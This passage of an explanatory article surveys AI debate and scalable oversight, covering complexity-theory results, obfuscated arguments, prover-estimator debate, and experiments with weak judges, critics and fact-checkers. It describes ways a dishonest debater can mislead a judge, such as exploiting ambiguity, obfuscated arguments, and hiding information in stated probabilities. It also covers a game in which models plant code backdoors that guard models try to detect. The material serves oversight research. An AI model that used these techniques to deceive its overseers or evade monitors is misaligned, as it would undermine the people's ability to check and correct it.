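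Each further statement adds a quantifier, because objections and the replies to them can also have flaws. The classes for every fixed number of statements, n, together make up the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, the class is PSPACE, which contains every question a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in Go when the rules limit the number of turns.

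Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge for whom best play in a debate of reasonable length leads to the right answer. The proof is short because theorists already knew that every such problem can be written as a formula like the one in the last row, and a debate is that formula played as a game.

If the debaters have 20 possible statements at each of ten turns, there are about 10 trillion possible debates, and the judge reads only one. That debate can still be good evidence if both debaters are strong, just as a novice who can count the score in Go can learn which of two professionals is probably better by watching them play.

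### Counting primes with a single test

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the number of primes up to some limit. There are 18 primes up to 64, but suppose Alice says there are 19. She must then say how many are in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. Bob disputes the count for one half, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

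| Range | Actual primes | Alice's claim | Her counts for the halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 18 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 7 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 3 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 51 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 51 is prime. The judge tests this one number, finds that it is 3 × 17, and declares Bob the winner. If Alice had started with the correct count, 18, she could have given true counts throughout, and the debate would have ended with a true claim whichever half Bob disputed.

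The judge did six additions and one test. Doubling the limit adds one round, so a debate about all numbers of up to 100 bits takes about 100 rounds. Without a debate, the best method Irving and colleagues cite would need on the order of 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a quadrillion.

Halving also works for a long simulation. Alice states the result at the end and at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains an error, and they continue until they disagree about a single step. Halving doesn't work if the simulation involves chance.

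### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes best play on both sides. Perfect play by the player defending the truth is enough for a correct verdict, but nobody knows in advance which player that is. In the prime example, Bob had to know how many primes were in each half. If he had disputed 1–32 in the first round, Alice could have defended her correct count of 11 and won with a false total.

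The theorem also assumes that the judge's final verdict is right. The judge can be misled along the way, as when Bali looked like the better vacation before anyone mentioned the passport. But human judges sometimes get the last step wrong too, and experiments are needed to measure how often. The judge must also be able to see the deciding evidence, so two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody can show the judge the coin.

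Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem removes one reason for pessimism, the idea that a weak judge can supervise only answers it could check alone.

### Questioning a copy of the opponent

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a 2019 test of debate at OpenAI, with people in all the roles. The questions were physics puzzles that debaters understood and judges found confusing. In free discussion, the dishonest debater could avoid awkward questions by changing the subject. The team therefore made each round about one disputed claim, and the winner of the last round won the debate.

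Dishonest debaters can exploit ambiguity. In a small example about counting primes, the dishonest side says there are two primes "between 5 and 10". If the range includes 5, the claim is true, but 5 gets counted twice because it is also among the numbers up to 5. If the range excludes 5, the claim is false because only 7 remains. A debater who can wait to see which part the opponent attacks can choose whichever meaning is convenient. In a real debate about a melting iceberg, "the iceberg" sometimes included the air bubble inside it and sometimes didn't.

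The remedy is cross-examination. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument was later attacked. If it answers consistently, the honest debater learns which part is false and can attack that part. If it doesn't, the judge can see the contradiction. With a language model, this only requires running the model again without the later messages. Nobody can copy a person, so the team proposed substitutes, such as a partner who waits outside and answers without seeing the rest of the debate.

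According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination extends what debate can settle in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, a class in which the evidence for an answer may be exponentially long. Alice couldn't write down evidence that long, but independent copies of her can answer questions about small pieces of it, and their answers must agree.

### Reading 23 bits of a million-step computation

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. They consider a computation built from m gates, each combining two bits into one. Suppose Alice says the final result is 0.

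1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. If Alice wrote 1 for the final gate, he can name that instead.
3. The judge reads the number of Bob's gate, which takes log₂(m) bits.
4. The judge reads Alice's value for that gate and for its two inputs, which takes 3 bits, and checks them against the rule for the gate.

The total is log₂(m) + 3 bits. For 2²⁰ gates, a little over a million, that is 23 bits.

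No method can do much better for a computation that uses most of its input. If the answer can depend on any of n input bits, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits, and choosing at random what to read saves at most a few. For a million-bit input, that minimum is about 20 bits. The number that suffices grows with the size of the computation, but so slowly that even 10¹⁸ gates would require only about 63 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they conclude that a million-bit input requires only around 20 queries, however hard the problem.

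The count doesn't include the million values Alice has to write or the work Bob does to find the wrong one. The proof assumes both have unlimited computing power. Three bits are enough to check a gate because it follows an exact rule, but to check one step in an argument about a drug trial, a person may have to read the whole study. The judge also has to know beforehand that the circuit computes the right thing, much as a judge with a certificate of optimality has to know that the constraints describe the real problem.

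### Replies that exist and replies that Bob can find

In the formula ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), y ranges over every possible reply. A real opponent can give only the replies it can find. If F is the set of those, then even a perfectly judged win for Alice supports only:

∀y ∈ F H(q, x, y)

Suppose Alice's program misbehaves on one secret 64-bit number. The claim that no violating input exists is then false, but Alice wins the debate if Bob can't find the number. More training would make F larger, but F might still not include a number that someone carefully hid.

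Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that people could exploit this gap in ordinary arguments. They had fixed several problems in the rules for physics debates, but found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. In these, both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they know the argument contains a mistake, but neither knows where it is. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

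The recipe is simple. To defend a false claim F, choose a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and argue:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these lines is wrong, but an opponent would have to know whether A is true to say which. If the opponent challenges the first line, the debater can choose another uncertain statement B and argue that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. Again, if A is false, exactly one of the two new lines is wrong. The debater can divide the second line in the same way. After ten rounds of dividing every line, the argument has 1,024 steps, and exactly one is false. An opponent who picks a step at random will almost certainly pick a true one.

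Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography that uses RSA-2048, a very large number set as a challenge for factoring methods. A standard test can quickly show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest Alice says that it is prime, picks a number X, and argues that there is no factor below X and no factor above X (leaving out 1 and the number itself). Bob knows from the test that at least one of these claims is wrong, but not which. If he chooses a half, Alice divides it again.

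This is the same game as the one about counting primes, and it shows how capable Bob had to be in that example. If he could always point to a half that contains a factor, he could use his own answers to find the smaller factor, which has at most 1,024 bits, in about a thousand steps. That would factor RSA-2048, which is far beyond any known method on an ordinary computer.

If the judge ruled against Alice whenever Bob was confident that her argument contained a mistake somewhere, a dishonest Bob could defeat any long, honest argument by saying he is confident of one. Whether Bob is honest or not, the judge sees a complicated argument in which every step that anyone checks is right, and two debaters who disagree about whether it is sound.

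A judge can't identify the dishonest argument by its length either. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of honest arguments about the same puzzles, and these reached around 30 claims before they were half complete. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim. Even that may not be enough, because if an argument has 100 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%.

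They don't think the RSA example would defeat a real debate, because Bob could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find, so his failure to find any means little. The physics arguments had no such obvious warning sign. However, one reply below the post acknowledges that nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, debate can essentially be trusted only for claims that the debater has the resources to verify. They compare these claims to the class MA, which resembles NP except that the judge may use random numbers. Experts often know things that they couldn't justify to a layperson in a step-by-step written argument. Debate was supposed to make such knowledge available to the judge, but obfuscated arguments make much of it unavailable again.

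### Making Alice write out the whole argument

One way to avoid obfuscation is to forbid Alice from leaving anything out. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove that the honest debater can then win with a reasonable amount of computation, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of the computation, Bob names one that is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Bob can find it by going through the steps in order, so he doesn't need to be much more powerful than Alice.

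In a "doubly efficient" debate, both the honest debater and the judge have a manageable amount of work. Some steps may depend on a human opinion, such as whether a contract clause is clear, and the debaters must predict what people would say. The judge consults people only about the disputed step, so the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so there is also a version for noisy judgements:

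1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next result is "yes".
2. Alice and Bob each contribute a random number, and the two together decide the result according to that probability. Neither can control it alone.
3. Bob can stop the debate and dispute the probability that Alice has just stated.
4. The judge collects fresh judgements on that step. If the share of "yes" answers is close enough to Alice's probability, she wins.

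If Bob never objects, the last result in Alice's transcript stands. In the paper's example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study, and the judge doesn't have to review the rest.

This version requires a limit on how small errors add up. If the probability of "yes" shifts by at most one percentage point for every human judgement, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most K points. The number of judgements the judge needs is proportional to K². In the worst case, K grows in proportion to the number of steps in the argument, T. The method saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T, so for a million steps, K must be well below a thousand.

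The published protocol has the judge take a constant number of samples of the disputed judgement, but that constant is large. With K = 1, it is about 20 million. A more careful analysis could presumably reduce this.

Even when a debate reaches the correct verdict, a debater can use it to influence what else the judge learns. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) prove that in this protocol, Alice can convey something unrelated to the question by shifting her probabilities slightly, which barely changes her chance of winning. A check across several rounds can catch persistent shifts, but it gives the judge more work.

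Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems apply only to arguments that a person could have checked by reading them in full. An AI system may reach a correct conclusion that has no written argument of manageable length. The theorems also assume that debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. They allow for judgements that vary at random, but not for a judge who is consistently wrong about certain questions.

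### Putting probabilities on the steps

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the short debates without requiring Bob to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely they are to be true. The debate then goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
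2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then offers a handful of smaller claims that would settle the matter.
3. Bob gives probabilities for these claims, including how likely each combination of them is.
4. Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities imply a change in the direction she named in step 2, and loses if they imply the opposite.
5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that claim.
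6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Alice also receives a small reward at the start, which depends on how well her answer agrees with Bob's first probability.

In the factoring example, Alice says that the number is prime. She divides the possible values of its smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but each range seems equally likely to contain the factor. He therefore gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, and he gives no chance to all ten being true. These probabilities are consistent with his view that the number isn't prime, although he hasn't said where the factor is.

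To gain, Alice has to show that one of Bob's probabilities is wrong. Suppose she picks a range at random and says that Bob's 90% probability that it is empty is too low, and the judge then checks the range. She gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that it is empty and loses 0.9 the one time in ten that it contains the factor, so on average she gains nothing. An obfuscated argument no longer helps her, because she doesn't know where the mistake is either.

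Bob could also be the dishonest one. He might give a low probability to a true conclusion while being almost right about every smaller claim, so that Alice can't find a large error to point to. The protocol prevents this only if the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever Bob's probability for each smaller claim is off by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion is off by at most ρ × ε, so a smaller ρ is better.

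Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of whether most studies of a drug show that it works. Suppose 80 out of 120 do. The majority disappears only if at least 20 of those 80, a quarter, turn out to be wrong. If exactly 20 of the 80 always fail, chosen at random, each has a 25% chance of failing and the majority is certain to disappear. Here ρ is 4, and it would still be 4 with 1,200 studies in the same proportions.

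By contrast, if a proof has 100 necessary steps and exactly one unknown step is wrong, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion fails for certain, so ρ is 100. Long mathematical proofs are therefore a bad fit for prover-estimator debate. The paper suggests that debaters might supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

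If a suitable stable argument exists and Alice can answer every question that comes up in it, she does best by telling the truth. If there is no such argument, Bob can stop her from doing well with a false one. The protocol is cautious and rejects some true claims whose only available arguments are unstable.

This can take a lot of computation. The bound on Bob's work contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of smaller claims in each round, and this factor is already about a billion for ten claims. Alice would therefore have to group the 120 drug studies instead of listing them all at once, and the grouping would have to preserve the stability. The reward for honesty also shrinks as the debate gets deeper. With d rounds, a useful training signal takes on the order of ρᵈ debates, which is about a thousand for ρ = 4 and five rounds. If Bob picked one of ten claims at random in each of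 five rounds, it would take about 100,000.

The authors admit several gaps:

- The guarantee is about averages. It says that training should lead to correct answers to most questions, not that the judge will be right in every debate.
- Nobody knows which practical questions have stable arguments, or whether the stability condition is necessary.
- Alice might hide information in her choice of smaller claims, and people might make systematic errors in the final check.

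An earlier version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. The July 2026 version corrects this.

The proof has another gap. It shows that for every Alice there exists a Bob who can match her without much more computation. As with the festival plans, the order matters, because a different Alice may need a different Bob. The authors therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step. The authors point out that nobody could run this procedure, so the proof establishes a "there exists" claim without giving a practical way to find the witness.

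### Whether debaters can learn to win

Lechner and colleagues' main objection to earlier theory is that a winning strategy for the honest side may exist without any training process finding it. They model training as a long series of questions. For each one, a Proposer gives an answer, a Responder argues against it, and both see the judge's verdict. Neither player knows in advance how the judge decides, and neither ever sees the correct answers. Lechner and colleagues measure success by how many answers the Proposer gets wrong.

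The usual objective of losing as few debates as possible is a poor guide for the Responder. In the worst case, the Proposer is right every time and the Responder loses every debate whatever it does, so giving up scores as well as trying. Lechner and colleagues construct a small example in which a Responder with this objective lets a wrong answer stand forever with probability one in four. If the Responder is instead penalised only for losing debates it could have won, the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5, however long the series lasts.

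Even with this better objective, debaters can do worse by opposing each other than by cooperating. In another constructed example, the correct answers are easy to learn, but the verdict on most questions depends partly on a hidden bit that is different for each question. Debaters who each try to limit their own worst-case losses can be wrong in half of the rounds, while debaters who cooperate to find the correct answers are wrong at most once.

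The cooperating debaters in this result aim for the right answer, though. People proposed debate for systems that might not, and two systems that cooperated to mislead the judge would face no opposition. The example is a good reason to study cooperative training, but it doesn't show that cooperation would be safe when the systems' aims are in doubt.

A single wrong verdict can lead to many mistakes. Let d be the largest number of mistakes that the best cooperating debaters can be forced to make when every verdict is right and they don't make random choices. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every d there are cases in which k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. They also give a randomised strategy that makes at most 16 × k × d mistakes on average. In ordinary learning of this kind, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, k wrong labels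 eventually lead to little more than k mistakes.

In one of their examples, cooperating debaters with a perfect judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, no matter how many questions they face. But if the judge gets an average of 100 verdicts out of 300 wrong, then for some arrangements of questions and errors, every strategy averages at least 150 mistakes, which is no better than tossing a coin.

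## What have experiments found when judges check such claims?

Experiments on oversight usually measure whether some kind of help leads judges to the right verdict more often, and rarely test whether the form of the claim matters. None of the experiments described here deliberately varied the quantifiers, for instance by giving the same judges a "there exists" claim and a "for all" claim about the same program. Any explanation below that appeals to quantifiers is therefore inferred from an experiment with another purpose. One can still ask what claim each judge faced, what would have refuted it, and whether the judge could have checked a refutation.

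| Task | Claim | Counterexample | Could the judge check one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming-contest solution | The output is right on every allowed input | An input with a wrong output | Yes, by tracing the code |
| Grid puzzle | Every cell of the proposed grid is right | A wrong cell | Indirectly, by testing the rule behind the grid on the worked examples |
| Question about an invented world | This answer is better than the other one | No single fact | Only one assertion at a time |
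| Long solution to an exam question | Every step is right | A wrong step | Yes, with enough expertise |
| Program with a possible backdoor | No input triggers hidden behaviour | A trigger | Yes, but nobody showed the judge one |
| Conference schedule | Every requirement holds | A broken requirement | Yes, by comparing a few entries |

Early results on debate depended heavily on what the judge could see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two debaters a story, while the judge saw only their arguments and some verified quotations. Debate raised the share of questions answered correctly from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges, compared with answering without any help. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat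 "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for an answer, on all nine tasks they tried. But when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than letting them answer alone.

In these comparisons, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that when debate beats such a consultant, it shows little more than that judges do better hearing both sides than sometimes hearing only the wrong one. In their small test on school mathematics, debate still did best, but adding turns made no difference. They suggest that the problems may have been too simple, since in theory longer debates help only with questions higher up the polynomial hierarchy.

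### A critic for code and logic puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate with judges that could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy condition had no critic, and the proposer defended the answer it had actually reached, which makes this a fairer baseline than the earlier one.

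The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly even if most answers are right.

In the table, "gain from debate" compares the full debate with consultancy, and "gain from first message" compares the critic's opening message with no message. Both are in hundredths of macro-F1.

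| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate | Gain from first message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 17.7 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 2.3 |

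Debate clearly helped the first three judges. For the last two, the differences could be due to chance, and the experiment was large enough that a true gain of more than about 3 to 5 points is unlikely.

Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected hardly changed. This matters for training because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for flawed work.

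Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a case in which the critic changed the verdict. The task was to build a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to s. The program rejected inputs only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the program on the sample inputs and one trivial case, found no problem and approved it. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave n = 3 and s = 3 as a failing case. The whole tree has size 3 and the other two subtrees have size at least 1 each, so the total must be at least 5. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program.

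The critic's first message produced nearly all of the benefit. In the three pairs that gained from debate, judges who saw only that message reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who saw the full debate. The form of the claim may explain this, though the experiment didn't test it. "This program works" is a "for all" claim, so a judge who has traced one failing input doesn't need to hear the author's reply. Rebuttals should matter more when the objection can itself be disputed, as in the vacation debate. Elasky and colleagues add that rebuttals might still be useful for training debaters, which they didn't try.

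How much a critic helps also depends on how good the judge is without one. The researchers repeated the judging for the first pair with simpler instructions, and again with a judge as large as the debaters.

| What the judge saw | 35B judge | 35B judge, simpler instructions | 122B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 |
| The answer and its author's defence | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
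| The answer and the critic's first message | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 |

The scores with a critic barely change, while the scores without one rise by up to 14 points. About half of the original 14-point gain for this pair therefore came from instructions that made the judge worse at working alone. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain, at least for code, because adding a second consultant did not significantly help the 35B judge and made the smallest judge worse.

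### When the critic made no difference

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. Neither condition held in the two pairs that gained nothing from debate. In all five pairs, the debater was better at verifying answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough for debate to help.

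The researchers reviewed transcripts that ended in a correct verdict to see whether the judges had done their own checking. In the three successful pairs, the judge did so in 78% to 100% of these transcripts, with or without a critic. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate was 67% to 82% without a critic and only 16% to 31% with one. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53% when a critic was added. These two judges tended to summarise the critic's objection as if it were testimony.

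In one case, a program gave the right result for every n from 1 upwards but printed the wrong number for n = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of checks in which the row for n = 0 relied on a special case that the code didn't contain, and it dismissed the objection with high confidence. It could have confirmed the counterexample by reading a few lines of code.

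The three successful pairs were also the most capable, so with only five pairs it is hard to tell whether these two conditions or general ability made the difference. In the code results, a program counted as correct if it passed the dataset's hidden tests, even if it would fail on an untested input.

### When a few checks make the verdict worse

In an experiment with Llama models, letting judges do a little fact-checking did harm. The debates were about three invented continents, each with a page-long description. An honest and a dishonest debater, both Llama 3.3 70B, had read the description, but the judge had not. The judge could ask another copy of the model a limited number of questions about whether the description supported an assertion.

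| Questions allowed | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for the test with 20 questions, which comes from 39. A test that small could show no dishonest wins even if the true rate were as high as about 7%.

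The larger judge mostly went wrong when the fact-checker misled it. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment and did not mention any dispute, but the fact-checker answered "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable. The smaller judge usually went wrong by picking a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater, having the fact-checker confirm it, and concluding that this debater was right.

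A typical question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economic position relative to its rival's. The answer rests on several facts, so a single true or false assertion doesn't settle it. The judges may have treated single facts as decisive anyway. This is again an inference, and a better fact-checker might have prevented many of the larger judge's mistakes.

### Knowing that a solution is wrong without knowing why

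A judge can also reject a bad answer for the wrong reason, and a verdict alone doesn't reveal this. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected long solutions to difficult questions in medicine, science, mathematics, law, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts marked where the flawed solutions went wrong. Models then had to say whether each solution was correct and identify the error if it was flawed. A Claude model compared the models' descriptions of the errors with the experts'.

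The first two rows below cover exam questions. In the last two, the solution is a program, and the model assesses someone else's argument about whether the program works.

| Material | Best model: correct or flawed? (F1) | Best model: what is the error? | Expert: what is the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.80 | 69% | not measured |
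| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Flawed arguments with the right conclusion | not applicable | 40% | 26% |

(F1 and percentages are different measures, so a gap between the columns doesn't by itself show that naming the error is harder.)

Comparing models shows more clearly that the two skills differ. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at recognising flawed solutions, but worse at identifying the error. A judge relying on GPT-4o would often have learned that a solution was flawed without getting a counterexample to check, much as in Saunders and colleagues' experiments with critiques.

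The last row covers arguments that correctly call a program right or wrong but give faulty reasons. "This program fails" is a "there exists" claim, and someone can defend it with a witness that doesn't work even though a valid one exists. Elasky and colleagues found a related problem in pilot debates on mathematics, where models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps, so a critic could refute the reasoning without refuting the answer.

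The low expert score suggests that people also disagree about what counts as the error in such an argument. The medical figure comes from one clinician, and a panel might have done better. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

### Searching for a backdoor without a critic

In the experiments on programming-contest tasks, a critic could hand the judge a failing input. In a game devised by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, the judge has to look for one alone. The game uses 225 contest-level Python programs:

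1. The attacker, a language model, thinks of five possible backdoors and builds the most promising one into a program.
2. It names an input that triggers the backdoor. The program must pass its original tests and give a wrong output on that input. The attacker has up to five attempts.
3. The guard, another model, reads the code without its comments or the trigger and says whether there is a backdoor. The majority of five such judgements decides.

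Fourteen models played both roles and received a separate rating for each. The ratings used chess's Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences. More capable models were better in both roles, but attack improved faster with capability than defence did.

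More capable models more often produced a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those from weaker models. Even the strongest attackers won only about half of their games against the weakest guards. The backdoors were also simpler than real ones, and often obvious to people.

Engels and colleagues used the trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 general points stronger than the overseer, allowing intermediate models to help. The estimate was 10.0% for backdoors and 51.7% for a debate game. The two figures aren't comparable, because a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates.

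Another weakness of the game as a measure of detection is that the guard sees only programs that contain a backdoor, so a guard that flagged everything would never lose. A guard's rating may therefore reflect suspicion as well as skill. The experiment also does not settle the disagreement between Wentworth and Christiano, because it measures only how well a judge finds a violating input. To test how easily a judge can confirm one, the experiment would have to give the guard proposed triggers, some real and some false.

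### Checking a claim piece by piece

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask how much a person can conclude from checking parts of a claim. In their example, an AI system proposes a conference schedule and says it has no conflicts. The organiser turns this into a list of requirements: every session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, and no two sessions that share a speaker or room may overlap. Ten sessions produce 100 requirements. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15, comparing those two entries is enough to refute the claim.

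Suppose a larger schedule has 200 requirements and violates exactly one. If we check k requirements at random, allowing repeats, we miss the violation with probability (199/200)ᵏ, just as random tests of a program can miss a bug.

| Method | Checks | Chance of missing the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Random, repeats possible | 50 | 78% |
| Random, no repeats | 50 | 75% |
| Random, repeats possible | 598 | 5% |
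| Random, no repeats | 190 | 5% |
| Every requirement once | 200 | 0% |

Checking the whole list takes much less work than making 598 random checks, and it gives a definite answer. Random checks are more useful when problems are widespread. If ten requirements were violated, 50 random checks would miss all of them only about 8% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also allow for mistakes by the person checking. Let J be the number of requirements and c the probability that the organiser carries out a check correctly. If the schedule has a conflict, a random check passes with probability at most r = 1 − c/J. The organiser starts an evidence score at 1 and divides it by r after every pass. The organiser rejects the claim if a check fails and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the error rate the organiser will tolerate. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of ever accepting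 a false claim is at most δ, however the AI answers.

The guarantee for true claims is weaker. If the AI answers adequately with probability a at each step and the organiser has time for K checks, a true claim that needs K passes is accepted with probability at least (a × c)ᴷ. With 100 requirements, c = 0.9 and δ = 5%, K is 332. Even if the AI always answers well, the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule is then 0.9³³², less than one in a quadrillion. The real chance may be much higher, since a careless organiser can also pass a check by accident, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. If only a fifth of the questions are random and the rest follow up on the conversation, K rises to 1,663.

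A full audit is better here too. An organiser who gets one check in ten wrong would miss a single conflict at most 10% of the time. A second audit would cut that to 1% if the mistakes were independent, and the two audits would take 200 checks in total.

Random checks work far better when each one tests the whole claim. Suppose an AI system multiplies two 20-by-20 matrices and claims that all 400 entries of its answer are correct. The judge can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. If any entry is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, so five checks done without mistakes miss the error at most 1 time in 32. Assuming certain rates of human error, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the judge's error rate is at most 3.3% with the five checks and at most 6.2% when redoing the multiplication directly.

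The guarantees require a known chance that each check will expose a false claim. Zhang and colleagues therefore exclude claims about how a program behaves on every input. They also exclude contested judgements, which have no agreed truth to check against.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations using only language models. One model answered a question, and a second could challenge, accept or reject the answer. They compared answers that the second model accepted without revision with all the others. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were right 93.5% of the time if Claude Haiku 4.5 had accepted them unchanged, and 51.1% otherwise. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of wrong initial answers unchanged but only 25% of right ones, so its acceptance was no sign that an answer was right. With GPT-5.5 answering and Gemini 3.1 Pro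 checking, 37% of wrong initial answers and 73% of right ones were accepted unchanged.

When Sonnet was instructed to defend a wrong answer to the science questions, Haiku, the verifier, accepted it in 6% of cases. The rate was 9% when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model. These simulations don't test the theorems, because the verifier didn't follow the prescribed checks or the rule for accepting an answer.

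Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out such checks. Zhang and colleagues propose a study in which some participants review a whole claim at once, some check fixed pieces of evidence, and some request evidence as they go, all with the same total time. The study would show whether smaller checks are easier for people, which the theory has to assume.

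## What happens when the question's terms are vague or its range is open?

A quantified claim needs a settled domain and a predicate that is clearly true or false of each thing in it. The conference schedule had both, since anyone could list its requirements and see whether two sessions overlapped. Many questions people ask AI systems lack one or the other, and a more capable critic can't fix that.

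### No procedure for choosing a fridge

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, discusses his disagreement with Christiano about whether checking is easy. He thinks most of the goods in his house are worse than they need to be in ways buyers don't notice, and he expects the same of safety research delegated to AI. In the comments, someone asked whether advanced AI would be solving problems outside NP, the class of questions whose yes answers are easy to check. One commenter replied that most real-world problems are outside NP, giving shopping for a fridge as the first example.

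The shopper wants the fridge that is best by their own long-term values. For this question to be in NP, someone would have to write a program that can confirm that a given fridge is the best. The commenter had no idea how to write it, even with a perfect simulation of the shopper to consult. People's stated wants and their choices can both differ from their long-term values.

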